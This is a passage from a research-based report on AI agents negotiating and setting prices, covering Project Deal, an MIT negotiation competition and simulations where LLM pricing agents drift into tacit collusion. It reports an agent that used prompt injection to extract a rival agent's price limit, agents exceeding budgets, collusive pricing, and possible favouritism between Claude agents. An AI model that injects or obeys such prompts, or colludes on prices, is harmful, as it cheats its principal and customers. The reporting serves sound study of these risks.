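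The model will appear to matter more than the instructions if the models differ a lot and the instructions differ only a little. Project Deal used Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the smallest and the most capable models Anthropic had at the time, so the gap between them was about as wide as one company's range allowed. Two leading models might differ much less, and instructions could then matter more.

If the finding holds more widely, people with little money could get worse deals, because stronger models usually cost more to run and a better prompt, though free, wouldn't make up the difference. In the Project Deal estimates, a buyer using Haiku couldn't save the extra $2.45 by instructing it to bargain harder.

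### Friendly colleagues and a single developer

Both experiments involved people who chose to work at an AI company, and the Project Deal participants had also volunteered to let an AI system trade their belongings, so they were probably keener on the idea than most people. Forty-six per cent said they would pay for a service like this, which is encouraging for an experimental product, but the figure would probably be lower among a random group of shoppers. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it, so some of the results may leave out people who lost interest.

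Colleagues also have reasons to be decent to each other. Mark wanted to seem nice because he would see these people again, and everyone had to hand over their goods in person, so anyone who lied about a bicycle would have had to face its new owner at work. Anthropic didn't design the market to be especially competitive or adversarial, and it expects companies to have different incentives from volunteers with a $100 gift. A company might write its listings to appeal to AI agents or try to trick them into revealing information, as some sellers did in Microsoft's market.

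All the agents in Project Deal were versions of Claude, which may have made them easier to deal with than a mixture of agents from different companies. The agent that bought the ping-pong balls did so because its owner had told it to buy a small gift for itself. When it explained this, the seller's agent replied enthusiastically that the balls were going to "a fellow Claude". Little was at stake in a $3 sale, but if agents gave better terms to other agents built on the same model, their owners would get worse deals. Project Deal could not show whether this happens, because it had no agents from other developers for comparison.

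Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. It benefits commercially if people believe that agents can trade for them or that its more capable model gets them better deals. But the Project Deal report includes results that don't help sell Opus, such as the eleven people who preferred their Haiku bundle, and it gives the statistical details behind its main claims, which makes them easier to question. The Decoder's account relies on the same figures, so it isn't an independent check. A useful next test would be run by an outside group, with agents from several developers, larger sums at stake and participants from more than one employer.

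## The MIT negotiation competition: which bargaining tactics work between agents

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference to the price, but those instructions came from a chat of less than ten minutes. A competition at MIT tested much more elaborate instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had people from dozens of countries write prompts for agents, which then bargained with each other 180,098 times.

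### The same model with 197 prompts

The competition drew 278 entrants. Nearly a third had considerable or extensive experience of negotiating, and about a fifth had no experience of computer science. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, and 254 of them then submitted an agent for a preliminary round about a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated over a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent played both roles against every other agent, so it negotiated 392 times over the chair alone.

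All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent's prompt began with standard instructions to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. Because the agents shared a model, the differences in their results came from the prompts and from chance.

In the chair negotiation, a shop would pay the seller $40 for the chair and would sell the buyer a similar one for $120. These were in effect their reservation prices, so a deal would give them $80 of gains to share. The researchers measured the value each agent claimed by how much it improved on the shop's offer. At a price of $90, for example, the seller would claim $50 and the buyer $30. About 32% of the chair negotiations ended without a deal, even though any price between $40 and $120 would have benefited both sides.

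Counting those failures as zero, the average agent claimed $27.64. The best claimed $49.13 and the worst $9.80, a wide range for copies of one model, though at least one entrant wasn't trying to win and gave their agent only the prompt "Be the worst negotiator possible".

### Claiming value and creating it

The chair negotiation is only about price. A rental contract has several terms, so negotiators can trade one for another, as the bracket workshop did when it gave a discount for early payment.

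Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to move in on 1 May and sign for two years. The tenant would rather move in on 1 June and sign for one year. Getting their preferred date is worth $600 to the landlord, who would otherwise have an empty flat in May, and $200 to the tenant. Getting their preferred lease length is worth $100 to the landlord and $500 to the tenant.

If they split both differences, the tenant moves in halfway through May and signs for eighteen months. Assuming that getting half of what they want is worth half as much to them, the landlord gains 300 + 50 = $350 and the tenant gains 100 + 250 = $350. If instead the landlord chooses the date and the tenant chooses the length, the landlord gains $600 and the tenant $500, which raises the total from $700 to $1,100. Negotiators call this logrolling. It creates value, whereas haggling over the rent afterwards would only decide how much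 of the $1,100 each side claims.

Agents earned points for the terms they agreed in the rental and employment contracts, or 500 points each if they reached no agreement. The value created was the sum of both sides' points. Completed employment deals were worth about 4,290 points, most of them within a hundred or so of that, while a failed negotiation was worth 1,000. Nearly all the difference in value created came from whether the agents reached a deal, rather than how cleverly they combined the terms. Most agents may have found the useful trades, or they may have missed the same ones.

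The researchers also had agents rate each negotiation with a questionnaire designed for people, covering their satisfaction with the outcome, the process and the relationship. These ratings have much the same limitation, because a good one mostly shows that there was a deal. They averaged about 5.7 after a chair deal, with little variation whatever the price, while the overall average implies about 3.4 when the agents failed to reach a deal. When a model rated transcripts of negotiations that people had already rated, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, so the ratings are a reasonable but rough guide to how a person would have felt.

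### Warm agents reach more deals

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance, so a prompt could score high on both. A warm agent is friendly and shows that it understands the other side's needs, while a dominant one is forceful and presses its own interests.

In the chair negotiation, 50 more points of warmth raised the chance of a deal from 68% to about 78% (somewhere between 73% and 82%, because the published coefficient is rounded). Dominance had no clear effect on whether agents reached a deal.

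The table shows roughly how 50 more points on each scale changed what an agent gained on average, with failed negotiations included.

| Negotiation | Average gain | Own warmth | Counterpart's warmth | Own dominance | Counterpart's dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37.34 | +$6.00 | +$13.50 | −$1.00 | −$2.00 |
| Used chair | $27.64 | +$3.00 | +$4.50 | +$3.00 | −$2.50 |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 | +149 | +26 | −22 |
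| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +228 | +325 | −17 | −51 |

All the warmth effects are statistically significant, but the dominance effects are significant only for the chair.

Warm agents did better overall because they reached a deal more often, but they got worse terms in the deals they made. Among completed deals, an agent with 50 more points of warmth did about $6 worse in the table negotiation and 90 points worse on the rental contract. The same increase in dominance gained an agent about $4 in the chair negotiation and 28 points on the employment contract. Vaccaro and colleagues also report that dominant agents created less value in the deals they made, a real but tiny effect of about 7 points out of 4,290 in the employment negotiation.

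One entrant based an agent called "The Art of the Deal" on Donald Trump's book and told it to use ruthless tactics. The agent scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), MIT Sloan's article on the PNAS study, reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. Selling the chair in one negotiation, it held out for $140, although the buyer had mentioned the $120 chair at the shop. It also let slip that the shop would give it only $40. The buyer left, and the two agents lost the $80 they could have split.

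"Therapist 2.0" combined the two traits, with 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt was to build rapport above all, then use whatever it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well on value claimed, value created and the counterpart's ratings. It persuaded one buyer to pay $126 for the chair, with a small cushion included, when the shop's price was $120.

The researchers found no sign that warmth and dominance strengthen each other, so an agent with both seems to get each benefit separately. Whether warmth itself caused these results is less certain, because entrants chose their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written more careful ones. The effect is too small to notice in a single sale, because the gain from one chair negotiation typically differed from the prediction by about $31. Over hundreds of sales it would matter, since most agents'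 average gains were within about $5 of each other.

### Preparing before each reply

The overall winner, NegoMate, used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its prompt made it analyse its role, rank its objectives, consider what the other side probably wanted and decide when to walk away. It hid these notes from its counterpart. NegoMate came first for points earned, second for the counterpart's ratings and third for value created. An earlier version of the paper gives the winning agent's deal rate as 81%, compared with averages of 63% to 69% in the final's three negotiations.

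The notes could directly affect the bargaining. In one chair sale, NegoMate set itself a minimum of $100, far above the shop's minimum of $40, and sold the chair for $100. It was acting like Schelling's stubborn negotiator, with a limit it had chosen itself, and would have lost the deal if the buyer had refused to go above $90. It was also careless partway through the sale, when it accepted an "offer of $100" although the buyer had just gone down to $90, and then carried on haggling.

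Careful preparation is standard advice for human negotiators too, but MIT Sloan points out that an agent can follow it more consistently than any person could over hundreds or thousands of negotiations. The evidence that reasoning made the difference is weaker than the evidence on warmth. It comes mainly from one very good agent whose prompt included many other instructions, so a fair test would run the same prompt with and without the reasoning. Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, so an instruction to prepare may help them less than it helped GPT-4o-mini.

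### Getting the other agent to reveal its limit

Another entry, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection to trick the other agent into revealing the concessions it was still prepared to make. In one chair sale, the buyer opened at $100 but disclosed after the injection that it would pay up to $120. Inject+Voss, the seller, immediately accepted $120, so it took all $80 of the gains and the buyer did no better than at the shop.

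The agent came second for value claimed. In an earlier version of the paper, it ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on counterparts, which hurt its overall score. In a real market, though, that impression would matter only if counterparts remembered the agent or told others about it.

The trick gets around the obstacle in the Myerson and Satterthwaite theorem, which is that each side has a reason to hide its limit. A person would probably find such a request odd and refuse, but GPT-4o-mini often treated it as an instruction to follow. In Microsoft's marketplace, prompt injection also worked on GPT-4o but mostly failed against the strongest models, so this trick may be much less profitable today.

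An agent that is too careful can miss a good trade. The landlord and tenant in the example can make theirs only if each finds out what the other cares about, and an agent that treats every question as an attack won't reveal that. According to Clubic, a French technology site relaying Financial Times reporting, Anthropic is working on this problem as it prepares negotiating standards for its agents. The company wants them to be wary of the other side's agent without becoming paranoid, and to know when to go back to their user.

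### Deals an agent should have refused

The competition couldn't test the important skill of walking away when no deal is worth making. Every chair negotiation offered $80 in gains from trade, so an agent that readily agreed usually served its principal well. If the shop had sold similar chairs for $30, no price would have suited both sides, but an agent good at reaching agreement might have made a deal anyway.

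*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), whose authors include Jiaxin Pei and Sandy Pentland of Stanford, simulates one LLM agent selling real consumer products to another. In a case described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900, when it should have walked away because the price was $400 over budget. Perhaps it treated getting a discount as success, much as the agents in Microsoft's marketplace tended to accept the first proposal they got.

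The simulation also put agents of different strengths against each other. Buyers with the weaker agent tended to pay about 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. These losses are closer in dollars than in percentages. For a phone that sells for $1,000 and costs the shop $800, 2% of the price is $20 and 14% of the profit is $28. The 14% is also a maximum rather than a typical loss.

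In 2025, Pei advised people to use shopping agents only to look for information. Models have improved a lot since then, but it is unclear how often current ones would still exceed a budget. The frontier models in Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench still lost money less obviously, by settling for too little.

Overspending is easy to prevent. Software outside the model can refuse any payment above the budget, even if the model has misunderstood the instruction. Walmart's spending limits are meant to do this. But a limit can't make an agent bargain well. If the buyer had set a limit of $1,000, the agent could still have paid $950 for a phone that another shop was selling for $850.

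### When both sides use the winning tactics

The competition's results suggest that agents would benefit if they all became warmer, but would gain little if they all became more dominant. If both agents in a chair negotiation had 50 more points of warmth, each would gain about $3.00 from its own warmth and $4.50 from the other's, assuming the effects add up. Their average gains would rise from $27.64 to about $35, because more negotiations would end in a deal. If both were 50 points more dominant, each would gain $3.00 from its own dominance and lose $2.50 from the other's. Among completed deals, even that small net benefit disappears, because each side's dominance shifts the price by about $4 in its own favour and the two shifts cancel out.

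In all four negotiations, an agent's warmth helped its counterpart more than it helped its own principal. People who care only about their own results therefore have too little reason to make their agents warm. Consistent with this, entrants who competed in both rounds made their second agent colder and more dominant on average, and most of them had seen how their first agent did against the others before revising it. The deal rate was 75% for the table and 68% for the chair, but the two negotiations were different, so it's hard to say whether this change lowered the rate.

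Ruthless bargaining may not gain a principal much. In Anthropic's book swap, according to Clubic, half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to try to make sure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents were twice as likely to accept a lower-ranked book, yet the ruthless ones scored only 0.02 higher on average. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12.

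If every agent prepared well, both principals would benefit when there were several terms to negotiate. In a lease negotiation, for example, the agents could more reliably find the trade between the move-in date and the length of the lease. If they were negotiating only over price, the advantages of preparation would mostly cancel out, as in the race for better agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

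Anyone can copy a good prompt, so the advantage it gives may not last long. According to Clubic, Vaccaro shares the worry that better agents could favour wealthier people, but also sees an opportunity for those who never had the time or money for a professional negotiator.

### What carries over from human bargaining

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that several findings about human negotiators also hold for agents. Friendliness helps people reach agreement, assertiveness gets them a larger share, and preparation helps with both. MIT Sloan quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, arguing against the belief that people might as well be rude to a bot because it has endless patience.

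It isn't so surprising that a language model responds to politeness as people do, since it learned from text that people wrote. Telling it to forget everything about negotiation can't remove what it learned. The result may not extend to software that didn't learn from such text. The fixed-rule arbiter in Cognizant's hotel demonstration, for example, would treat a polite bid and a rude one alike. Future language models could also learn to ignore tone, especially if developers train them to get better prices.

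The researchers compare their findings to the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. "Nice" programs, which were never the first to betray, did best. The resemblance is fairly loose, because Axelrod's programs met the same opponent many times in a row, so cooperating now could bring cooperation later. The most successful program, tit for tat, also punished betrayal. The MIT agents kept no memory from one negotiation to the next, and warm agents gained by avoiding a breakdown in the current negotiation.

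Firms' agents will often deal with the same supplier again, and memory of past deals could change which tactics work. An agent that had lost money to Inject+Voss could refuse to deal with it again. An agent that remembered that a particular warm agent always gives way in the end could open with a lower offer.

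## Pricing agents that keep prices high without being told to

Memory matters between rival sellers too, because tacit collusion depends on each seller expecting the other to retaliate if it cuts its price. Suppose two shops sell similar lamps. Each makes a profit of $10 a day if both charge a high price, and $6 if both charge the competitive price. If one shop undercuts the other, it makes $18 that day, but the other then retaliates, and both make $6 a day from then on.

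Undercutting therefore gains $8 once and loses $4 on every later day. Whether it pays depends on how much the shop cares about later profit. Let *δ* be what $1 of tomorrow's profit is worth to the shop today, so that $1 the day after tomorrow is worth *δ*², and so on. Keeping the high price is then worth 10 + 10*δ* + 10*δ*² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − *δ*), and undercutting is worth 18 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*). The high price lasts only if

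10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 18 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 10 ≥ 18 − 12*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 8/12, or about 0.67. The 8 is the one-day gain from undercutting, and the 12 is the fall from $18 to $6 once retaliation begins. A shop that values tomorrow's dollar at 80 cents gets $50 in today's money from keeping the price high and $42 from undercutting, so it keeps the price high. If it values tomorrow's dollar at 50 cents, the figures are $20 and $24, so it undercuts.

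Almost every business values a dollar of tomorrow's profit at 67 cents or more today, so shops that reprice daily easily meet the condition. The condition can fail if price cuts are hard to see. A shop that undercuts a competitor who takes *n* periods to react earns $18 in each of those periods, and the condition becomes *δⁿ* ≥ 8/12. If the shop values a dollar of profit each month at 98% of a dollar earned the month before, it would have to undercut unnoticed for more than 20 months to come out ahead.

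Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the shops will reach the high price, because charging the competitive benchmark every day is also an equilibrium, whatever *δ* is. The worry is that pricing software might move the shops from the competitive price to the high one without an agreement.

Researchers need a way to compare how far prices have moved in markets of different sizes. The profit-gain index is

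(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

where the monopoly profit is what each seller would make if a single owner set both prices. Suppose that is $10 for the lamp shops. If each actually makes $9, the index is (9 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. It is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 when the sellers do as well as a monopolist, and it can be negative. It measures only the outcome, so two shops that have never thought of cutting their prices could score the same as two that keep each other in line.

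### Learning to punish a price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which competing programs set prices using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the total profit, now and later, from charging a given price after a given set of recent prices.

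Suppose the entry for charging $1.80 after both sellers charged $1.80 is 100. The program charges $1.80, makes a profit of 10 and reaches a situation where its highest entry is 110. If *δ* is 0.95, the new estimate based on this result is 10 + 0.95 × 110 = 114.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program moves the entry a tenth of the way there, to 101.45. It usually charges the price with the highest entry, but occasionally tries another at random in case that price is more profitable. Since the table has separate entries for what to do after a competitor's price cut, the program can learn to retaliate.

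The programs settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the benchmark. When one undercut, the programs charged low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. Nobody had designed them to do this, and they could not communicate.

Calvano and colleagues emphasize the punishment because high prices could also come from bad learning. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, programs also held back output, which raises prices. They held back even more when they had no memory of past actions and so couldn't punish anyone. A firm would presumably soon stop using software that overpriced by mistake, but it has no reason to do so if the software keeps prices high because undercutting would be unprofitable.

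However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to settle down. At one price change a day, even 100,000 would take about 270 years. Prices did begin to rise much earlier.

### Petrol stations that switched to pricing software

The German petrol study by Assad and colleagues provides evidence from a real market. Stations don't announce what pricing software they use, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. If at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer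 of 2017, about when suppliers began to promote such software widely.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. For example, a station might buy the software just as a nearby competitor closes, and its margin would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore relied on how widely the station's brand had adopted the software, which probably affects the station's own decision but has little to do with local conditions.

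With this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In places with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted than where none had, close to the 36% that Reid and colleagues give. In an earlier working paper, Assad and her colleagues estimated the average effect at 9% and the effect in two-station markets at 28%, with no change when only one of the two adopted. The estimates changed a good deal between versions, but in both, the large increases came where every station had the software.

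Better demand forecasts alone would not easily explain this pattern, because they should also help a lone adopter or a station with no competitor nearby. Clark and Ershov also report that after adopting the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Germany publishes petrol prices, so software can spot a cut almost at once. In the lamp example, a response that fast would leave a shop that cut its price with extra profit for an hour instead of a day.

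Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved. They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same pricing software. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If one supplier sets prices for two competitors, high prices may result more from the shared supplier than from independent programs learning to retaliate.

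### Two language models and 300 prices

An LLM has already learned from text, so it doesn't need a long training period in the market where it sets prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether LLM agents would also price above the benchmark. It used nearly the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues, with two sellers setting prices in each of 300 periods.

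Each unit costs a seller $1. (The researchers also ran the market with all prices multiplied by 3.2 and by 10, and converted the results back.) If a seller charges *p*, the attraction of its product is *w* = exp((2 − *p*)/0.25), and it sells

100 × *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 1)

units, where *w*₁ belongs to its own product and *w*₂ to its competitor's. The 1 represents buying nothing. A cheaper product wins more customers, but not all of them.

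The competitive benchmark is $1.47. At that price, each seller sells about 47 units and makes $22.29. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92 for each, sell about 36 of each and make $33.75 on each. If the 100 units represent 100 customers, 94 of them buy at the benchmark price and only 73 at the monopoly price. The higher price takes money from the customers who still buy, and it also prevents 21 worthwhile sales, which hurts customers and reduces output.

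The cartel condition is easier to meet here than for the lamp shops. If a competitor charges $1.92, a seller profits most from undercutting it by charging about $1.66, which brings in about $41 for one period. The sellers can keep the monopoly price if *δ* is at least (41.2 − 33.75)/(41.2 − 22.29), or about 0.39.

The agents knew none of these figures. Each agent saw its own cost and a price above which no customer would buy. It also saw both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, but only its own sales and profit. Fish and colleagues didn't tell the agents that the competitor was also software, and the agents could not exchange messages. An LLM retains nothing between calls, so each agent wrote down plans and insights, which the experiment's software put into its next prompt.

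In one sample log, an agent charged $1.75 in the fourth period against its competitor's $2.50 and made $52.90. By the ninth period both charged $1.80, and the agent made $32.66. That price is far above the benchmark, and the agent's profit in the ninth period gives an index of 0.90. Yet its notes read like those of a seller trying to compete. It had written that the best price was a little below the competitor's, but that very low prices could hurt profit.

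Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues had five models each set prices without a competitor. Only GPT-4 reliably found the monopoly price. Claude 2.1 refused to finish the task in two of its three runs, citing concerns about manipulating prices or taking advantage of consumers. GPT-4's written notes seem to have helped, since it found the monopoly price in all twelve runs with them but in only six of twelve without them.

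### One sentence in the prompt

Fish and colleagues told every agent that its top priority was to maximise long-run profit, then varied the lines that followed. One version, which I'll call the profit wording, warned against actions "which undermine profitability".

The undercutting wording invited the agent to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

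Fish and colleagues ran each wording 21 times and averaged prices and profits over the last 50 periods. Both wordings led to prices above the benchmark. Under the undercutting wording, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit was $28.62, which gives an index of 0.55. Under the profit wording, prices were much higher, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

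The reminder about lower prices seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to, since it gave them no new information. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether undercutting usually sells more, all of them said yes, whichever wording they had.

The same thing happened in auctions where two agents bid for an item worth the same to both and the winner paid its own bid. Some agents read in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, and others that higher bids win more often. For an item worth $10, agents with the lower-bids prompt made an average of $1.15 per auction. Those with the higher-bids prompt made 6 cents, because they bid almost the full value.

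Fish and colleagues also added a line to the undercutting version saying that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. An agent that cares less about the future should be more willing to undercut, but the average price stayed at $1.69. The researchers take this as a sign that the high prices are robust. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instruction didn't say how strong the preference should be. An agent that values the next period's dollar at 95 cents prefers its profit sooner, but 0.95 is still far above the threshold of 0.39.

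Results also depend on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, before testing some remedies. The profit wording again led to higher prices. Under that wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, though only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the undercutting wording, 29% of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

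Fish and colleagues reran the profit wording in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit $27.19. The price was 71% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level and the profit 43%, though the researchers describe both as about halfway. If both sellers had charged $1.79 throughout, each would have made about $32.50, so prices must have differed considerably between sellers, periods or runs. That looks less like a well-run cartel than GPT-4's near-monopoly profits did. In follow-up work, the researchers found that Claude and Gemini models also tended to set high prices, to varying degrees. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* describes another simulated duopoly, by Neves and Bussmann, in which LLM sellers settled on prices above the competitive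 level without being told to.

When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it replied that it wouldn't, and that doing so was illegal and unethical in many places. The answer may be accurate about forming a cartel, but sellers can't rely on it to predict the prices two such agents would reach by watching each other.

### Plans to avoid a price war

Calvano and colleagues' distinction between collusion and bad pricing also applies to LLMs. Fish and colleagues could investigate it more easily because their agents wrote down plans before setting each price.

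The plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit wording. This shows only a correlation between such sentences and high prices. Whatever set the prices could also have produced the text.

To find out, the researchers rewound the simulations to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence from another run about avoiding a price war. They then let the agent set its price again and compared the new price with the original. Across 3,024 trials, the new prices averaged about 4 cents higher. The increase was nearly 6 cents for agents with the undercutting wording and 2 cents for those with the profit wording, perhaps because the second group was already inclined to avoid price wars. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead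 lowered prices by about 4 cents.

This is good evidence that what the agents wrote affected what they charged. But 4 cents is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the benchmark and the monopoly price, and the method measures only the immediate response to one planted sentence. Concern about price wars is probably one of several causes of the high prices.

The agents also reacted to each other's prices. When a competitor's price was 10 cents lower in one period, an agent given the profit wording priced about 1 cent lower in the next, and roughly half of that carried over to the period after. With the undercutting wording, the response was only 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues see this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several periods.

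It would be a very mild punishment. Suppose a seller drops from the monopoly price of $1.92 to $1.66 and stays there. If its competitor responds as these averages suggest, the competitor will eventually lower its price by only about 5 cents, and the undercutter will keep making about $39 a period instead of $33.75. The agents may well react more strongly to a large, deliberate cut than to the small price changes that make up most of the data, but testing that would take an experiment with such cuts. However, when the researchers paired an agent that had the profit wording with one that had the undercutting wording, the undercutting agent charged less and made more money.

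So these agents may have kept prices high partly because of a caution they learned from text, and not because undercutting would have lost them money. Customers pay the same either way, but the reason affects how long the high prices would last, since a firm that noticed undercutting wouldn't lose money could tell its agent to do it.

### Letting software improve the prompt

Firms increasingly leave prompt writing to software that tests a prompt and revises it based on the results. Tian (2026) examined how this affects prices in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*.

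Two GPT-5.2 agents, each with one product, set prices for 30 periods in four simulated markets with different demand. They began with a basic prompt about maximising profit. Another LLM then read both agents' records and wrote a page of strategic advice, which both agents received before they played the markets again. Tian repeated this for three rounds. He told the LLM writing the advice to keep it general, without specific prices, and forbade it to pass secret information through the prompt.

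Prices were already above the benchmark before any optimisation. Afterwards they were steadier, and the two sellers shared the profit more evenly, but their total profit didn't change significantly. Tian measured coordination by how far each seller was from its own monopoly profit. For example, if each would make $10 under a monopoly, sellers that make $13 and $5 are an average of $4 away. If they make $9 each, the total is still $18, but the average distance is only $1. By the third round, the average distance was significantly smaller than at the start (*p* = 0.03). This is fairly modest evidence, because there were only four markets and any of three rounds could have shown a difference.

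The advice also kept prices steady and above the benchmark in four markets that the optimising model had never seen, so it wasn't specific to the original markets. A firm could therefore tune a prompt in a simulation and use it in another market, avoiding the long and costly learning period that made Q-learning programs impractical.

Some of the advice would plausibly help keep prices high. After the second round, agents were advised to "ratchet" their prices upwards when competitors' prices rose, while keeping the same relative discount. If both sellers do this, each increase encourages another. Other parts are harder to call collusive. The final version recommended being cheaper than the leading seller and avoiding the highest price, but with two sellers and no ties, one must have the highest price. If both tried to avoid it, prices would presumably fall.

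The larger problem is that both sellers used the same advice, and Tian gave the optimising model the goal of raising their combined profit. If each seller had its own optimiser working only for its own profit, the optimisers might have advised undercutting the other seller. The experiment is most relevant to markets where competing firms buy their pricing agents from one supplier, as many German petrol stations may have done.

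### From two simulated sellers to real markets

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they studied only one length of time. Demand followed a fixed formula, except for small random changes in one test. Costs never changed, no new seller could enter, and each agent saw its competitor's exact price after every period. A real shop that loses customers may not know whether a competitor has cut its price or demand has fallen. Sellers may also find it harder to coordinate in larger markets or when they use different models.

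The customers could only buy or not buy. If they had their own agents, those agents could ask each shop for a private discount, and that shop's competitor might never find out. In the cartel condition, that would make *n* large and undercutting more attractive. Agents that only compare public prices would have the opposite effect, because every shop could see a price cut as soon as customers did. Whether buyers' agents weaken or strengthen tacit collusion may therefore depend on whether they bargain or just look up prices.

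Firms have begun to use this kind of software. Fish and colleagues cite a press report that several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite research by Adams and colleagues, who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had risen more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Neither is evidence of collusion. The airline report is about charging travellers closer to the most they can pay, which an airline can do without cooperation from competitors, and markups could have grown faster for the same reason.

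The LLM experiments show that agents can end up charging well above the benchmark without being told to collude, at least with some models and prompts. None of these studies shows LLM agents keeping prices high together in a real market. The petrol study comes closest to showing tacit collusion by software outside a simulation, but that software wasn't an LLM.

A convincing field study would need much of what the petrol researchers had: detailed prices, a good estimate of costs, and some way to tell when each seller switched to an LLM. Researchers could then check whether margins rise only when all competitors in a market have switched. The agents' written plans might also help an investigator, if firms keep them, but a search for mentions of price wars would miss a lot. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war.

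## What makes collusion between agents hold or fail

In most pricing experiments so far, copies of one model compete on price using the same data. Real competitors are rarely that similar. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one condition at a time to see which differences lower prices.

Their market used the same demand formula and costs as Fish and colleagues' experiment, so with two sellers the competitive benchmark was again $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. The agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and didn't know the formula. Each set of sellers played ten runs. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods.

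### Patience and information

Keppo and colleagues told each agent how much to value later profit. A patient agent valued the next period's dollar at 95 cents, and a myopic one ignored the future. Two patient agents settled at an average of $1.80, 22% above the benchmark, while two myopic agents averaged $1.47. A mixed pair averaged $1.62, 10% above the benchmark.

This fits the cartel condition, which requires both sellers to be patient enough. But most of that 10% could arise without collusion. If the myopic seller always makes the most profitable reply to the other's last price, the patient seller can raise the myopic seller's price by setting its own a little high. The patient seller earns most by charging about $1.64, and the myopic seller's best reply is then about $1.55. Those prices average 8% above the benchmark, even though neither seller would punish the other. In one typical run,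 the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the myopic one $1.60.

In another pairing both agents were patient, but one of them couldn't see its competitor's past prices. The average was $1.58, only 7% above the benchmark. A seller that doesn't notice a price cut won't retaliate, which makes cutting more tempting. In the earlier example of the lamp shops, undercutting gained $8 once and lost $4 a day afterwards. If the other shop notices a cut only with probability *ρ*, the high price lasts only if

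*δ* ≥ 8/(8 + 4*ρ*).

The threshold is 0.67 when the other shop notices every price cut, 0.80 when it notices half of them and 0.95 when it notices one in ten.

In one run, the agent without the data held its price at $1.60. The other tried $1.65, got no reaction and eventually settled at $1.55 to win customers. The first agent didn't respond, though it could have worked out what had happened. Demand never changed in this market, so a drop in its sales at $1.60 had to mean that its competitor was charging less.

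### Why three sellers charged more than two

More competitors should make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues report how far patient agents priced above $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers: 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The rise at three is odd, and it is larger than these figures show because the competitive price falls as sellers join.

The demand formula gives the right comparison for each market.

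| Patient sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise above $1.47 | Rise above own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% | 22% |
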